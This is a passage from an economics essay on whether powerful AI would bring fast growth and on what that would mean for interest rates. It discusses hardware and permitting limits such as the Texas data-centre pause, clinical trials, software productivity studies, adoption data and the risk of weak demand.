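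where *g* is measured growth. The table shows the real interest rate with impatience at 1%.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured growth of 2%, no improvement in quality | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Measured growth of 2%, plus 8% better quality each year | –2% | 3% | 13% |

Better quality lowers the interest rate only if γ is below 1. Chow and colleagues' survey evidence implies a γ of about 0.5, which supports Decker's argument, but most economists use 1 or more. At exactly 1, the improvement has no effect on the rate, and an economy that is really growing by 10% a year looks normal, with measured growth of 2% and an interest rate of 3%. If statisticians counted the better quality, measured growth would be 10% and the real rate on an inflation-linked bond would be high (11% with γ at 1).

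Decker's argument also requires people to know what is coming. A person who has never imagined the treatment for ageing won't save for it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations have different implications for other prices. Some entries below are results from the models, and the rest follow from their logic.

| Explanation | Growth | Share prices | Wages | Corporate bond yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
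| Scarce genius | Slow | Firms that own something scarce gain, others lag | Ordinary pay stagnates or falls | Fall with Treasury yields |
| Workers who can only buy safe assets | Fast | Low compared with expected profits | Workers expect to lose most of their pay | High compared with Treasury yields, especially for risky firms |
| Fear of job loss | Fast or slow | Low compared with expected profits, if shareholders are worried too | Less secure, not necessarily lower | Fall less than Treasury yields |
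| Owners who save more | Fast in the boom, slow afterwards | Jump in the boom, then partly fall back | Rise, but by less than output | Rise in the boom, then fall, as Treasury yields do |
| Safer government debt | Slightly faster | Rise with profits | Rise with productivity | Fall less than Treasury yields |
| Better goods | Fast, but partly unmeasured | Rise if interest rates fall | No clear prediction | Fall with Treasury yields |

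Two of these explanations could keep real rates near or below today's level during double-digit growth: a sharp divide between workers and shareholders, and better or new goods. A slump or a scarce input would give low rates with low growth. Fear of job loss could keep rates low with slow or fast growth, though it would have to be intense to offset growth of 10%.

Corporate bonds are probably the most useful test. If investors want safer assets or trust the government more, Treasury yields should fall further than corporate bond yields. If people are saving more or firms want to borrow less, both yields should fall together. Andrews and Farboodi found that both fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. This fits a general rise in saving slightly better than a rush into government bonds, but it would also fit a drop in investors' growth expectations.

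Wages would help distinguish between the remaining explanations. Treasury and corporate yields could both be low because the owners of capital save a lot, as in Caballero's account, or because genius is scarce, as in Benzell and Brynjolfsson's. Ordinary workers would earn more in the first case and less in the second.

AI companies could also find it expensive to raise money even when Treasury yields are low. In Maresca's 2026 model, the government can borrow at close to 0% after inflation while shareholders expect a return of more than 20%. An AI company that sells shares to pay for a data centre would have to offer that higher return.

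## Whether the AI systems could remove physical, legal and human constraints

The case for modest growth depends on something the economy needs staying scarce for decades. People who expect fast growth can agree about what is scarce in 2026 but think that investment, or the geniuses themselves, will end the shortage sooner.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

An input's marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of it. If an air force has more pilots than planes, the marginal return to another pilot is close to zero. Amodei suggests treating intelligence the same way, and asking how much being smarter would help with a particular task and how soon. He lists five limits:

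- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to grow, and each experiment may depend on the last.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
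- Nobody can break the laws of physics. Computers, for example, need a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit of information.

Chaos is hard to overcome because small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast grow tenfold every five days, measuring today's conditions ten times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only five more days.

Amodei expects the limits to constrain the AI systems heavily at first and to loosen as the systems find ways around them. AI physicists can't obtain new data just by thinking, for example, but smarter engineers might build the next accelerator sooner. His view is therefore closer to the economists' than it appears from his growth figures. A 15-year forecast would include ten years of faster growth if the main limits loosened after five years, but none if they took 15 years to loosen.

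### Chips, power and robots

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) argues that once AI can do all the thinking, the slowest-growing essential input will be hardware, such as chips and robots. In the paper's model, extra thinking adds little without machines to act on it. But firms can build more machines, and in the long run output grows as fast as the stock of machines. Unless hardware became more productive, the scarcest kind would have to double about every seven years for output to grow 10% a year, and in under three years for it to grow 30% a year.

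Only the first row of this table shows a pace that an industry has already reached. The others are rough calculations.

| Stock | Doubling time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of AI chips | 10 months | The recent pace, as Trammell and Korinek estimate it |
| Robots | 2.6 years | Factories make 40% as many robots each year as already exist, and 10% wear out |
| Power supply in Texas | 6 years | The state adds 66 gigawatts in five years to a peak of about 90 |
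| All machines and buildings | 35 years | The economy invests 24% of its output |
| All machines and buildings | 10 years | The economy invests 40% of its output |

The last two rows assume, as before, that capital is worth three years of output and loses 6% of its value each year. They suggest that an economy couldn't grow by 30% a year just by building more of everything it has now. It would have to invest in whatever was scarcest, or get much more output from each machine.

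Chips could soon run short of electricity. At the recent pace, computing capacity would grow 64-fold in five years. Even if chips did four times as much work per unit of electricity by then, they would need 16 times as much power. That increase is feasible while AI uses a small share of the power supply, but much harder once AI uses a large share.

Robots would be affordable even in large numbers. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial robot system at $100,000. At that price, 85 million robots, or one for every two American workers, would cost $8.5 trillion. Spread over ten years, this is a little under 3% of US GDP a year. But the world would need many more robot factories, and the robots would have to be able to do the jobs. Growiec and colleagues think AI may take longer to replace people in physical work than in mental work.

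A shortage of hardware would slow growth, but it wouldn't keep interest rates low. If capital earned all income and were still worth three years of output, $100 of capital would earn $33 a year, or $27 after wear and tear. Firms would be willing to borrow at rates far above today's, so interest rates would probably be high before growth became very fast.

### The pause in Texas

Developers can't connect a data centre to the grid if the authorities refuse to approve it, however much money they have. On 3 August 2026, the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered state agencies to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' use of power and water. By then, large users had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy,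 water usage audit* (2026). About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

ERCOT postponed its first group study of these projects and stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 megawatts or more. A separate halt on environmental permits lasted from September to mid-November, but by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. The audit is due on 10 December, and the state's utility regulators plan to discuss it a week later. A longer halt could follow, because the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium on data centres, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports.

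Companies will build far less than the 474 gigawatts. The chair of the utility commission has said that much of the demand will never come to Texas. In September ERCOT put only 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its study and left out projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts.

Companies can also avoid the pause, which Jacobs points out in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* doesn't apply to projects that supply their own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory. If every new AI chip in the world came into use four months late, computing capacity would be about a quarter lower than otherwise, so the pause in Texas must have had a much smaller effect.

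A country of geniuses might have got the projects through sooner. It could have answered the audit's more than 250 questions in an afternoon. Better-run companies might have avoided the audit, since only 28 of the 377 that received an earlier state survey on water and power replied. Better engineering could reduce the noise and the demand for water. But voters can still object to having a data centre nearby, and they may object more as AI spreads. Jacobs notes that New York already has a statewide moratorium. Political limits can therefore tighten as the technology improves, unlike most of the constraints on Amodei's list.

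Refused permits also affect interest rates differently from a shortage of machines, because a company that can't connect a data centre has no reason to borrow to build one. The extra profit goes to companies that are already connected. If permits rather than factories limited the number of AI systems, growth and interest rates could both stay low.

### What better prediction could do for drug trials

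Drugs are a small part of GDP, but they show how much of a legal delay comes from the law and how much from the thing it regulates. A company usually tests a new drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks its safety in a small group. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs that the drug works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

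Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but he blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. Statistical theory supports this explanation, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's benefit. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs about 400 people in each group if the benefit is a fifth as large as the typical difference between patients, but only 25 if the benefit is four times larger.

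Making a drug more effective doesn't reduce the number of people needed to test its safety. To be reasonably sure that a side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000, a company must treat about 3,000 people without seeing it.

| Stage | What better prediction could save | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Work on drugs that would fail, and some animal studies | Making the drug and growing cells |
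| Phase 1 | Tests of unsuitable doses | Watching people for harm |
| Phase 2 | Trials of drugs that don't work | Waiting for patients to respond |
| Phase 3 | Many of the patients, if the benefit is large | Long-term results and rare side effects |
| Review | Analysis and paperwork | Whatever checks the law requires |

The largest gain would probably come from avoiding failures. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and better prediction raises this to one in two. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long.

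Amodei is more optimistic and thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. His example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months and he thinks they could have approved in about two. But COVID was spreading fast, so researchers could see within months whether vaccinated people were catching it less often. A drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease might take years to show any benefit, because the disease develops slowly.

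For such diseases, researchers need an early sign in the body that reliably predicts the later outcome. Amodei thinks such markers may be the most important missing tool for developing drugs against ageing. Showing that a marker for ageing works could take decades if researchers had to start from scratch, but it might be much faster with stored blood samples from people whose later health is already known. Every trial after that could use the marker, so researchers might have to go through the long wait only once.

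### Research that has to wait

A biology project might need ten experiments in a row, each lasting six months, with another five years of thinking and organising in between. Infinitely fast thinkers would cut the total from ten years to five, but they couldn't shorten the experiments by making cells divide faster. To finish in one year, they would also have to choose their experiments so well that two were enough.

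It can, however, run many projects at once. If a thousand teams each worked on a different disease, discoveries would arrive far more often, even if each one still took five years. Amodei relies on this when he guesses that powerful AI could make the most important biological discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

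His main evidence is that scientists often could have made great discoveries much earlier. Researchers had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. A small number of scientists also make a large share of the discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill.

This makes a large speedup plausible, but it does little to support the figure of ten. In hindsight, we can see that CRISPR deserved attention among many bacterial oddities, but nobody counts the ones that would have led nowhere. Successful scientists also attract more money and better colleagues, so their repeated success reflects more than talent.

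Even a tenfold speedup would take time to reach the economy. If the geniuses arrived in 2028 and took five years to produce their first large wave of discoveries, it would come in 2033, and firms would then have to build factories to use those discoveries.

AI research involves less waiting but needs a lot of computing power. Researchers must often train a model to find out whether an idea works, and AI systems that do research run on chips that could otherwise be used for those tests. If the number of chips stayed the same, ten times as many AI researchers would each have less than a tenth as much computing power for experiments. They could test ideas on smaller models, but an idea that works in a small model sometimes fails in a large one. More chips would ease the shortage, so a pause on new data centres also slows AI research.

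### Work that people want from people

Some people might still want a human nurse even if a robot could do the job perfectly. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an opinion article by an Oxford researcher, calls fast growth an illusion because AI will do little to raise productivity in child and elderly care, construction, hospitality and personal services. It estimates that manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20% of the US economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by only 20%.

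That estimate is generous in one respect, because people wouldn't buy twice as much legal advice just because lawyers could provide it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain would be 11–13%. But the estimate is conservative in assuming that AI only doubles productivity, and only in a fifth of the economy. A country of geniuses could affect much more than that, including construction, since people can enjoy a house that humans didn't build.

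With an elasticity of 0.5 and people free to change jobs, about half of today's spending would have to stay with human workers to prevent a boom, since automating the other half would bring growth of just under 10% a year over 15 years.

Nobody knows the true share, partly because today's spending doesn't show why people choose human workers. A patient may want a human nurse because robots are clumsy, in which case a better robot would change her mind. Or she may want company from someone who understands what it is like to be ill, which a robot can't offer however skilled it becomes. Price also matters, since someone who pays $30 an hour for a human carer when a robot costs $25 might choose the robot if it cost $1.

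However, demand for human attention could also rise. People with plenty of everything else could afford to pay much more for it, and there are only so many hours of it in a day. The Korea Times article adds that longer lives could mean more elderly people who need care, especially if treatments for dementia lag behind the rest of medicine. Medical advances would then worsen the shortage of carers.

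I find it hard to believe that half of spending depends on a pure preference for people.

But human work could easily account for half for another decade or more if we also count the jobs that robots can't yet do well.

This kind of scarcity is more compatible with low interest rates than a shortage of machines. Care needs few machines, so most of the money spent on it goes to wages. If human work earned half of all income and the elasticity were 0.3, this scarcity would also meet Benzell and Brynjolfsson's condition for falling interest rates. However, carers whose pay was rising quickly would have less reason to save, which would push rates back up.

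### Software as a test

Programmers already use AI heavily and face few of the physical and legal limits that slow down medicine or the building of power stations. Their work therefore shows what happens when one part of a job suddenly becomes much faster.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

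| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work still needed between writing code and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and that work. Customers were also an obstacle. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any.

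An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap with older tools. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a single software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. Part of that increase may have had causes other than AI. He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month and attributed a roughly 1.46-fold increase to AI.

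The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so the changes weren't just smaller pieces of the same work. But the study doesn't measure how valuable the extra code was. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on its use of AI tools. Even there, the gain was smaller in older code (about 12%) than in newer code (44%).

Each code reviewer soon had about twice as many pull requests to check, which was too much work, so the company automated much of the checking. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, but this crude measure would miss many hidden faults.

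These studies offer some support to both sides. They are good evidence that a huge improvement in one task can produce a small improvement in the final product, even in an industry with no clinical trials and little machinery. Demirer and colleagues' elasticity is lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, which supports caution about the first years after a breakthrough.

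But the elasticity only measures how much the remaining human work holds back output, not how long people will go on doing that work. At He and colleagues' company, AI systems far less capable than the ones Amodei describes took over much of the reviewing within months of the reviewers becoming overloaded. A system better than the best engineers could also test the software, fix its faults and decide when it was ready to release.

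Neither study can show whether the same would happen in a hospital or on a building site, where physical work follows the thinking. Software will provide a better test as AI improves. If releases start to grow as fast as commits, the human bottleneck was temporary. If releases catch up but people still don't use the new apps, the limit is demand, which more code can't remove.

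## How quickly firms and governments would put the AI to use

The AI would add little to output until firms and governments put it to use. Programmers can install a new tool in minutes, but a hospital or tax office may need years to change how it operates. Amodei and his critics both expect a delay, but they disagree about whether it would last a few years or a few decades.

### Four dates

Narayanan divides the path from research to economic effect into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. The table applies these stages to a law firm, building on an example from the legal review site Jotwell.

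| Date | In a law firm | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| A capability exists | A language model can read and compare court rulings | Research and training |
| A product exists | A company sells a research tool based on the model | Making the tool reliable and easy to use |
| Firms adopt it | Lawyers use the tool for their research | Security checks, contracts and learning |
| Firms reorganise around it | The firm hires fewer junior lawyers and stops charging by the hour | Changes to jobs, pay and professional rules |

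Forecasts that the geniuses will arrive in 2027 or 2028 concern the first date, but the largest economic gains usually come after the last.

### Why the costs come first

Firms have to spend money on reorganising before they earn anything from it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) shows how this can make a useful new technology appear to have no benefit in official statistics.

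Suppose a company pays its staff to spend a year designing an online ordering system and teaching customers to use it. The staff produce fewer goods that year, and measured productivity falls because the statistics largely miss the new methods and skills they create instead. Later the new methods raise output without more staff or machines, so measured productivity grows faster than actual productivity. Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, like the letter J.

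In the simplest case,

missed productivity growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of the existing stock).

For example, suppose firms spend 1% of output on AI equipment, and for every dollar of that spending they make $3 of other investment that official figures miss. If equipment spending grows by 50% a year and the stock of equipment by 20%, official figures understate productivity growth by 3 × 1% × (50% − 20%), or 0.9 percentage points. Once spending grows more slowly than the stock, the figures overstate productivity growth instead.

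Computers are the best-known case of a technology that was slow to raise productivity. In 1987, roughly two decades into the computer era, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Electrification had earlier taken about a generation to raise productivity, because owners had to rethink the layout of their factories.

In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after counting hidden investment related to computers and software. Their revised abstract gives a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. An error of that size matters when productivity grows by 1% or 2% a year, but it is too small to hide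 double-digit growth.

The estimates also depend on share prices. When a company's market value exceeds its visible assets, the method treats part of the difference as hidden investment, so overexcited investors would make that investment look too large. A company that reorganises around a disappointing technology also has the same early dip in productivity, without the later rise. Weak productivity in the first years of AI therefore isn't evidence that a boom is coming, though it is compatible with one.

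### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", compare AI to electricity. They expect its effects to be profound but gradual, even if its abilities improve fast. Prospect reports that they think AI will take decades to transform most fields.

Their main claim is that the slowest steps lie outside the technology, so a better model doesn't remove them. Air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone involved knows what the delay costs. In AI as Normal Technology they add two reasons why adoption might raise output less than expected:

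- Earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of many jobs, and regulation often protects the slow parts that remain.
- Some work is a contest. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors propose measuring it separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The distinction matters to employers because if an AI bookkeeper gets 98% of invoices right but nobody can tell which 2% are wrong, someone still has to check all of them.

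Narayanan and Kapoor also object to how people measure adoption. A company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but this shows only that they have access to it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included those who only had it transcribe their notes. About 12% asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

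They report that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. These models work through a problem before answering and were much better at hard questions. Use of them rose sharply after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, because it chose the type of model automatically and users no longer had to pick one from a menu. Better product design removed that barrier quickly, but others, such as a hospital's legal liability, are harder to remove.

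Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis could be wrong, and say that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They doubt that even self-improvement would remove the outside obstacles. Their doubt is plausible for obstacles such as laws and professional codes, but less so for unreliable software or badly designed products, which a country of geniuses should be able to fix.

### Slow sectors and institutions

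The economist Tyler Cowen trusts AI researchers on what the technology will be able to do and historians of technology on how long people will take to use it. Combining the two, he expects AI to add about half a percentage point to yearly growth, though he calls the number "very much a guess" (*Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, 2025). In a May 2026 talk, he still expected growth of about 2.5% instead of 2%, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026).

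Tyler Cowen's argument is a version of the weak-link theory in which the weak links are institutions. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen*, recorded in 2024, Cowen guesses that government accounts for 18% of the US economy, healthcare for almost 20% and education for 6–7%. Adding non-profit organisations brings his estimate to about half of the economy. These sectors are slow to change, as he illustrates with university committee meetings on AI in the curriculum, and customers can't easily leave them for a faster competitor. He thinks replacing them would take about 30 years.

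Half is probably too high, because the categories overlap. Public schools belong to both government and education, and non-profit hospitals to both healthcare and the non-profit sector. Even if half is right, the other half can move quickly, and its growth would have to rise by only one point for the whole economy to grow half a point faster. Slow institutions alone don't explain such a small increase, so Cowen also has to rely on obstacles in the fast sectors. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) quotes him on several, including energy, data and "human stupidity".

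An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave people 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been, and 22% richer after 40. Cowen calls this an enormous difference, but it would be a surprisingly small effect if it were all a country of geniuses achieved.

Cowen's best evidence is perhaps that US growth has been steady for so long, though he admits he can't explain why. Patel raised the obvious counterexample, China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Cowen replied that China started from an income of about $200 per person. The comparison would become relevant if AI left rich countries as far behind what was technically possible as China was then, but those countries would have no one else's example to copy.

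### Fast but not instant

Amodei accepts much of this. In February 2026 he told Patel that he was 90% confident of a country of geniuses within ten years, and that its economic effects would be "extremely fast, but not instant". He describes two exponential curves, one for what the models can do and a later, slower one for their spread through the economy. He says this spread is still faster than that of any previous technology.

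Amodei's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer at a large company could install it as easily as one at a start-up, but the large company adopts it months later. Its lawyers have to approve the contract, its security team has to test the software, and someone has to persuade managers to spend perhaps $50 million and then plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Amodei adds that Anthropic's customers are moving much faster than large companies usually do. He measures the delay in months, while Cowen and Narayanan measure it in decades, partly because he is describing the third date in the table and they are mostly describing the fourth.

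Even at Anthropic, the benefits of AI tools have lagged their adoption. Some of its engineers had stopped writing code themselves by February, yet Amodei put the overall speedup from coding models at perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

Patel thinks that people use slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models can't yet do. Companies hire people all the time, although it takes months and a new employee may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI worker should be much easier to take on. It can read a company's files in minutes, and once one copy does the job well, the company can run a thousand more. Wages worldwide total more than $50 trillion a year, so employers have a strong incentive to try. If they still prefer people, Patel concludes, the AI must be missing something, such as the ability to learn on the job. He still pays people to pick good clips from his interviews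 because he can't train a model to his taste over several months.

If Patel is right, slow adoption in 2026 is a poor guide to the future. Amodei's geniuses would by definition have the abilities that current systems lack, so they could spread much faster. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't redesign the factories around them, they could also help firms adopt them by rewriting old software, drafting the security review and training the staff. In the J-curve model, this would make the hidden investment cheaper and the productivity dip shorter.

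But hiring a person is easy partly because employers, courts and insurers have had centuries to decide who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake. An AI system can write the proposal for a hospital's ethics committee, but the committee still has to meet and accept it. Cowen made this point about his university committee, which he said would have no trouble producing a report. An AI's ability to install itself therefore helps most in firms whose managers can decide to change on their own, and least in government.

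According to Fortune (2026), Amodei is confident that the technical milestone is near but less certain when the revenue will follow. Anthropic spends more cautiously than its largest rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

### What the adoption figures show

Much of the dispute is about which past technological change AI will resemble. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements over AI's effect on society depend more on beliefs about technological change than on technical facts. Adoption data can't settle which beliefs are right, but they show how fast AI has spread so far.

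The Census Bureau regularly asks US businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The share stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By July it was 22%, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

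Around the new year, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, which is almost exactly what happened. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that their predictions for the first half of 2025 were also accurate. Between December and May, 20–23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, which means few were planning a sudden rush.

If the share of US firms using AI keeps rising by six percentage points a year, it will reach half by early 2031. If it keeps growing by about 35% a year instead, it will reach half by early 2029. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. But until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and it now asks about AI used in any business function, so the apparent slowdown to 35% may not be real.

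Counting firms also gives a tiny shop the same weight as a large bank. Weighted by employment, 32% of firms used AI at the turn of the year. Allen cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, which suggests that many employees started using AI before their employers did.

The figures by industry partly contradict Cowen. Education is among the sectors that use AI most, along with information, professional services and finance, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Construction, transport and farming are well behind. But the survey covers businesses, so it leaves out state schools and government offices, which Cowen expects to be slowest.

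Large companies have gone further, but with little effect on earnings so far. *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on earnings was unchanged at 37%. The J-curve predicts this for companies that are still reorganising, but it would also happen if the agents weren't worth their cost. If the J-curve explanation is right, companies that adopted early should soon report higher earnings.

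### What customers pay

AI companies' revenue, by contrast, has grown very quickly. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), put annualised revenue above $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is roughly a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. None of these figures is audited. The early ones are Amodei's rounded statements, and the latest comes from a single unnamed source.

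Even if these figures are only roughly right, spending on Anthropic's products grew several-fold while the share of US firms using AI rose by about a fifth. A firm counts as a user whether it asks a chatbot for one advertisement or runs thousands of agents, so most of the recent growth in spending must come from customers who use AI more heavily, customers abroad or customers who switched from a rival.

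Revenue shows how much customers value AI better than a count of firms does, because customers have to pay for it. But $65 billion is only about 0.2% of US GDP, and it is a cost to customers, who gain only if the AI is worth more to them than they pay. Revenue also can't keep growing tenfold each year. From $10 billion at the end of 2025, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2029. Amodei expects growth to slow, and suggests that even a country of geniuses might multiply revenue by three to ten each year, which would still be unprecedented for a company with sales in the hundreds of billions.

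### The same gain at different speeds

Suppose AI eventually doubles what the economy produces, on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table shows what happens if the doubling begins now and takes 5, 15 or 30 years. The last two columns assume that investors foresee this growth and that, as in Chow and colleagues' survey evidence, each percentage point of expected growth adds about half a point to real interest rates.

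| Time to double | Yearly growth from AI | Total yearly growth | Rise in 10-year real yield | Rise in 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15% | 17% | 3.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 15 years | 4.7% | 6.8% | 2.4 points | 1.2 points |
| 30 years | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |

The same technology, with the same final gain, can produce explosive growth for a few years or merely good growth for a generation, depending on how quickly firms and governments put it to use. A doubling of output over 30 years comes closest to Moll and Imas's baseline.

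However, adoption of a technology usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If AI went from 1% to 99% of its eventual use over 15 years along a standard S-shaped curve, more than two fifths of the gain would come in the middle three years. AI alone would then add about 10% a year to output, after several years of seeming to do very little. If adoption took 30 years, AI would add about 5% a year at its peak.

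The 30-year yield rises by the same amount in every row because, in all three cases, people are twice as rich by the time a 30-year bond pays out. It reflects how much investors expect AI to achieve by then, but not how soon. The 10-year yield is more sensitive to speed, and a quick doubling that began now would push it well above the 30-year yield.

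## Whether demand and GDP statistics would keep up with what AI can produce

Even after firms adopt the AI, its output raises measured GDP only if somebody buys it and statisticians count it. With too few buyers, people get less than the AI could make for them, but if the statistics miss much of the output, people are better off than official growth suggests.

### Who would buy the output

Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts with equipment that belongs to ten owners. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner consumes ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. If machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income, and total demand is the owners' 200 items a day. The machines could supply 10,000, so the owners have no reason to build more of them.

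In a modern economy, the same thing would happen in four steps:

1. AI takes over most jobs, so income moves from workers to the owners of capital, land and energy.
2. Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.
3. Goods get cheaper, but people already have enough of most things and buy only a little more.
4. Firms see few customers, so they don't invest what the owners save.

In Imas's numerical example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. People also buy a baseline amount that doesn't depend on their income. GDP is then

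baseline spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend).

At first, wages are 60% of income, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar on average, and baseline spending is 38. GDP is therefore 38 ÷ 0.38, or 100. AI then cuts wages to 5% of income and lowers prices by 30%. People now spend 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, while lower prices raise baseline spending only from 38 to 40. GDP falls to 40 ÷ 0.765, or about 52.

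The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. With the rest of Imas's numbers unchanged, GDP shrinks under these conditions:

| Rise in baseline spending | GDP falls if wages drop below |
|---|---|
| None | 60% of income |
| 5% (Imas's example) | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 6% |
| More than 111% | GDP can't fall |

In the example, GDP starts to shrink when the wage share falls by just three points, which seems far too fragile for a real economy. If people kept spending the same number of dollars on goods that cost 30% less, baseline purchases would rise by 43%, and the limit would be 37%.

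Imas argues that people can have enough of something, and gives lighting as an example. Light became 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't use 40,000 times as much. A reader replied that people do use about 13,000 times as much. If that is even roughly right, lighting is a better example of how far demand can grow than of people having enough.

### Lower interest rates, investment and transfers

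This example leaves out investment. Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall until firms borrow the extra savings. Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. After wages collapse, firms would have to invest more than half of output to keep GDP at 100. If they don't, GDP falls to about 37, because weak sales discourage investment, which weakens sales further.

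Weak demand would bring both low growth and low real interest rates. The central bank would cut rates to revive spending, but it can't push them far below zero because savers would hold cash instead. With inflation at 2%, the lowest possible short-term real rate is about –2%. The Federal Reserve's policy rate was 4% in November 2026, which left about four points to cut.

Fornaro and Wolf think low interest rates could turn an AI slump into a boom, but the central bank might reach the lower limit on rates. They also suggest employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes, which would reduce the cost of hiring workers and support workers' incomes.

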